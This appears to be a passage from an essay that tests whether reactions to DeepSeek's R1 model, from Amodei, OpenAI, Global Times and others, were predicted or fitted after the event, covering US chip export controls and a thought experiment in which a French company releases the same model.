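Someone who fitted R1 to a position they already held can make the same arguments as someone who predicted it, so it helps to check whether the speaker made the prediction before the event. Amodei had predicted that training would become more efficient, but not at the rate he later relied on. In 2020 his team published an estimate that better algorithms were making training about 1.68 times as efficient each year. His argument about V3 depends on an estimate of about four times a year, which appears in the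 essay as a guess made after the event.

Washington had closed the H800 loophole in its export controls more than a year before R1, so supporters of the controls did not invent it to explain DeepSeek's success. The opponents' theory that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more inventive also predates R1, and appears in a Global Times editorial from December 2024.

It also matters whether the speaker can say what would count against the conclusion, and by when. UnHerd (2025) complained that advocates of sanctions always say they will work "if only we wait long" enough. The complaint is fair against anyone who gives no date, but Amodei did give one. He told ChinaTalk that the critical period would be 2026 and 2027, or 2030 at the latest. (The UnHerd article had its own prior commitment. It treated the failure of sanctions against Russia as already clear, and R1 as another case of the same thing.)

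Speakers should also state what a policy is meant to achieve. The Diplomat's *DeepSeek Reflects Both the Success and Failure of US Tech Containment* (2025) argued that export controls can succeed and still miss their ultimate strategic goal. The H800's slow interconnect made DeepSeek's work harder, but DeepSeek still came close to o1. Someone who decides afterwards whether the goal was to make that work harder or to prevent that result can call the controls either a success or a failure.

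R1 has little bearing on Amodei's main reason for the controls, which was to give the United States time to work on safety. He told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend perhaps six months making its own systems safe, but if the two countries were level, neither could risk slowing down. He thought controls were the best way to create such a lead, although he admitted that the effort might be futile. R1 made a two-year lead look harder to achieve, but his reason for wanting one still applied.

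By these checks, Amodei did not retrofit his recommendation, though he did read the evidence selectively. He made forecasts that could fail, and one did. He had predicted that several companies would be able to make good reasoning models only for a short time. OpenAI does worse, because it had made nearly all its requests before R1 and then used R1 as a reason for granting them. Global Times does worst, because it did not allow for any result that would have counted in favour of the controls.

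### The same model from a French company

Suppose a company in Paris had released the same model on the same day, at the same price and with the same paper. Comparing the likely reactions with the real reactions to R1 helps separate what people thought about the model from what they thought about China.

| Reaction to R1 | With a French company |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's shares fall | Much the same |
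| Other laboratories adopt the training method | The same |
| Altman reconsiders open models | Probably the same |
| OpenAI complains of distillation | A commercial dispute |
| Governments ban the app from official devices | Mostly gone |
| Both sides cite the model in the debate over chip controls | Almost entirely gone |
| "Sputnik moment" | Gone |

Nvidia's shares would probably have fallen even if R1 had come from another country, because investors feared that its cheaper method meant AI companies would need fewer chips. Some of the public interest would probably have been the same too. Amodei suspected that R1 drew so much attention partly because it was the first model to let users read its reasoning.

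But the reaction would probably have been smaller. Amodei told ChinaTalk that people who had not followed the field took notice because the company was Chinese, and that some may have been thinking of a stereotype about cheap Chinese goods. Urbanomic's *Apology for Western Theory of AI* similarly traces the surprise to Western assumptions about what Chinese AI was like. The French case has a precedent. In December 2023 the French company Mistral released an open-weight mixture of experts that about equalled GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Developers were enthusiastic, but Nvidia's shares did not crash and senators did not compare it to Sputnik. The precedent is rough, because GPT-3.5 was a year old by then and no longer OpenAI's best model.

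A reaction to R1 can depend on DeepSeek being Chinese without being prejudiced. The chip controls apply to China and not to France, so only a Chinese model could test them. Chinese law also gives governments a real reason to keep DeepSeek's app off official devices. But nationality is a poor reason to believe things about the model itself, such as that it was cheap because somebody copied it or that a government must have planned it. One test is whether people who found those explanations obvious for a company in Hangzhou would have accepted them as quickly for one in Paris.

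If R1 had come from France, it would even have counted against one of the arguments that were based on it. In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI contrasted American copyright law with the European Union's, which lets authors and publishers opt out of having their work used for training. It warned that such rules make data harder to obtain, especially for small companies with little money. A small company matching o1 under those rules would have been evidence that AI developers could manage without the freedom OpenAI was asking for.
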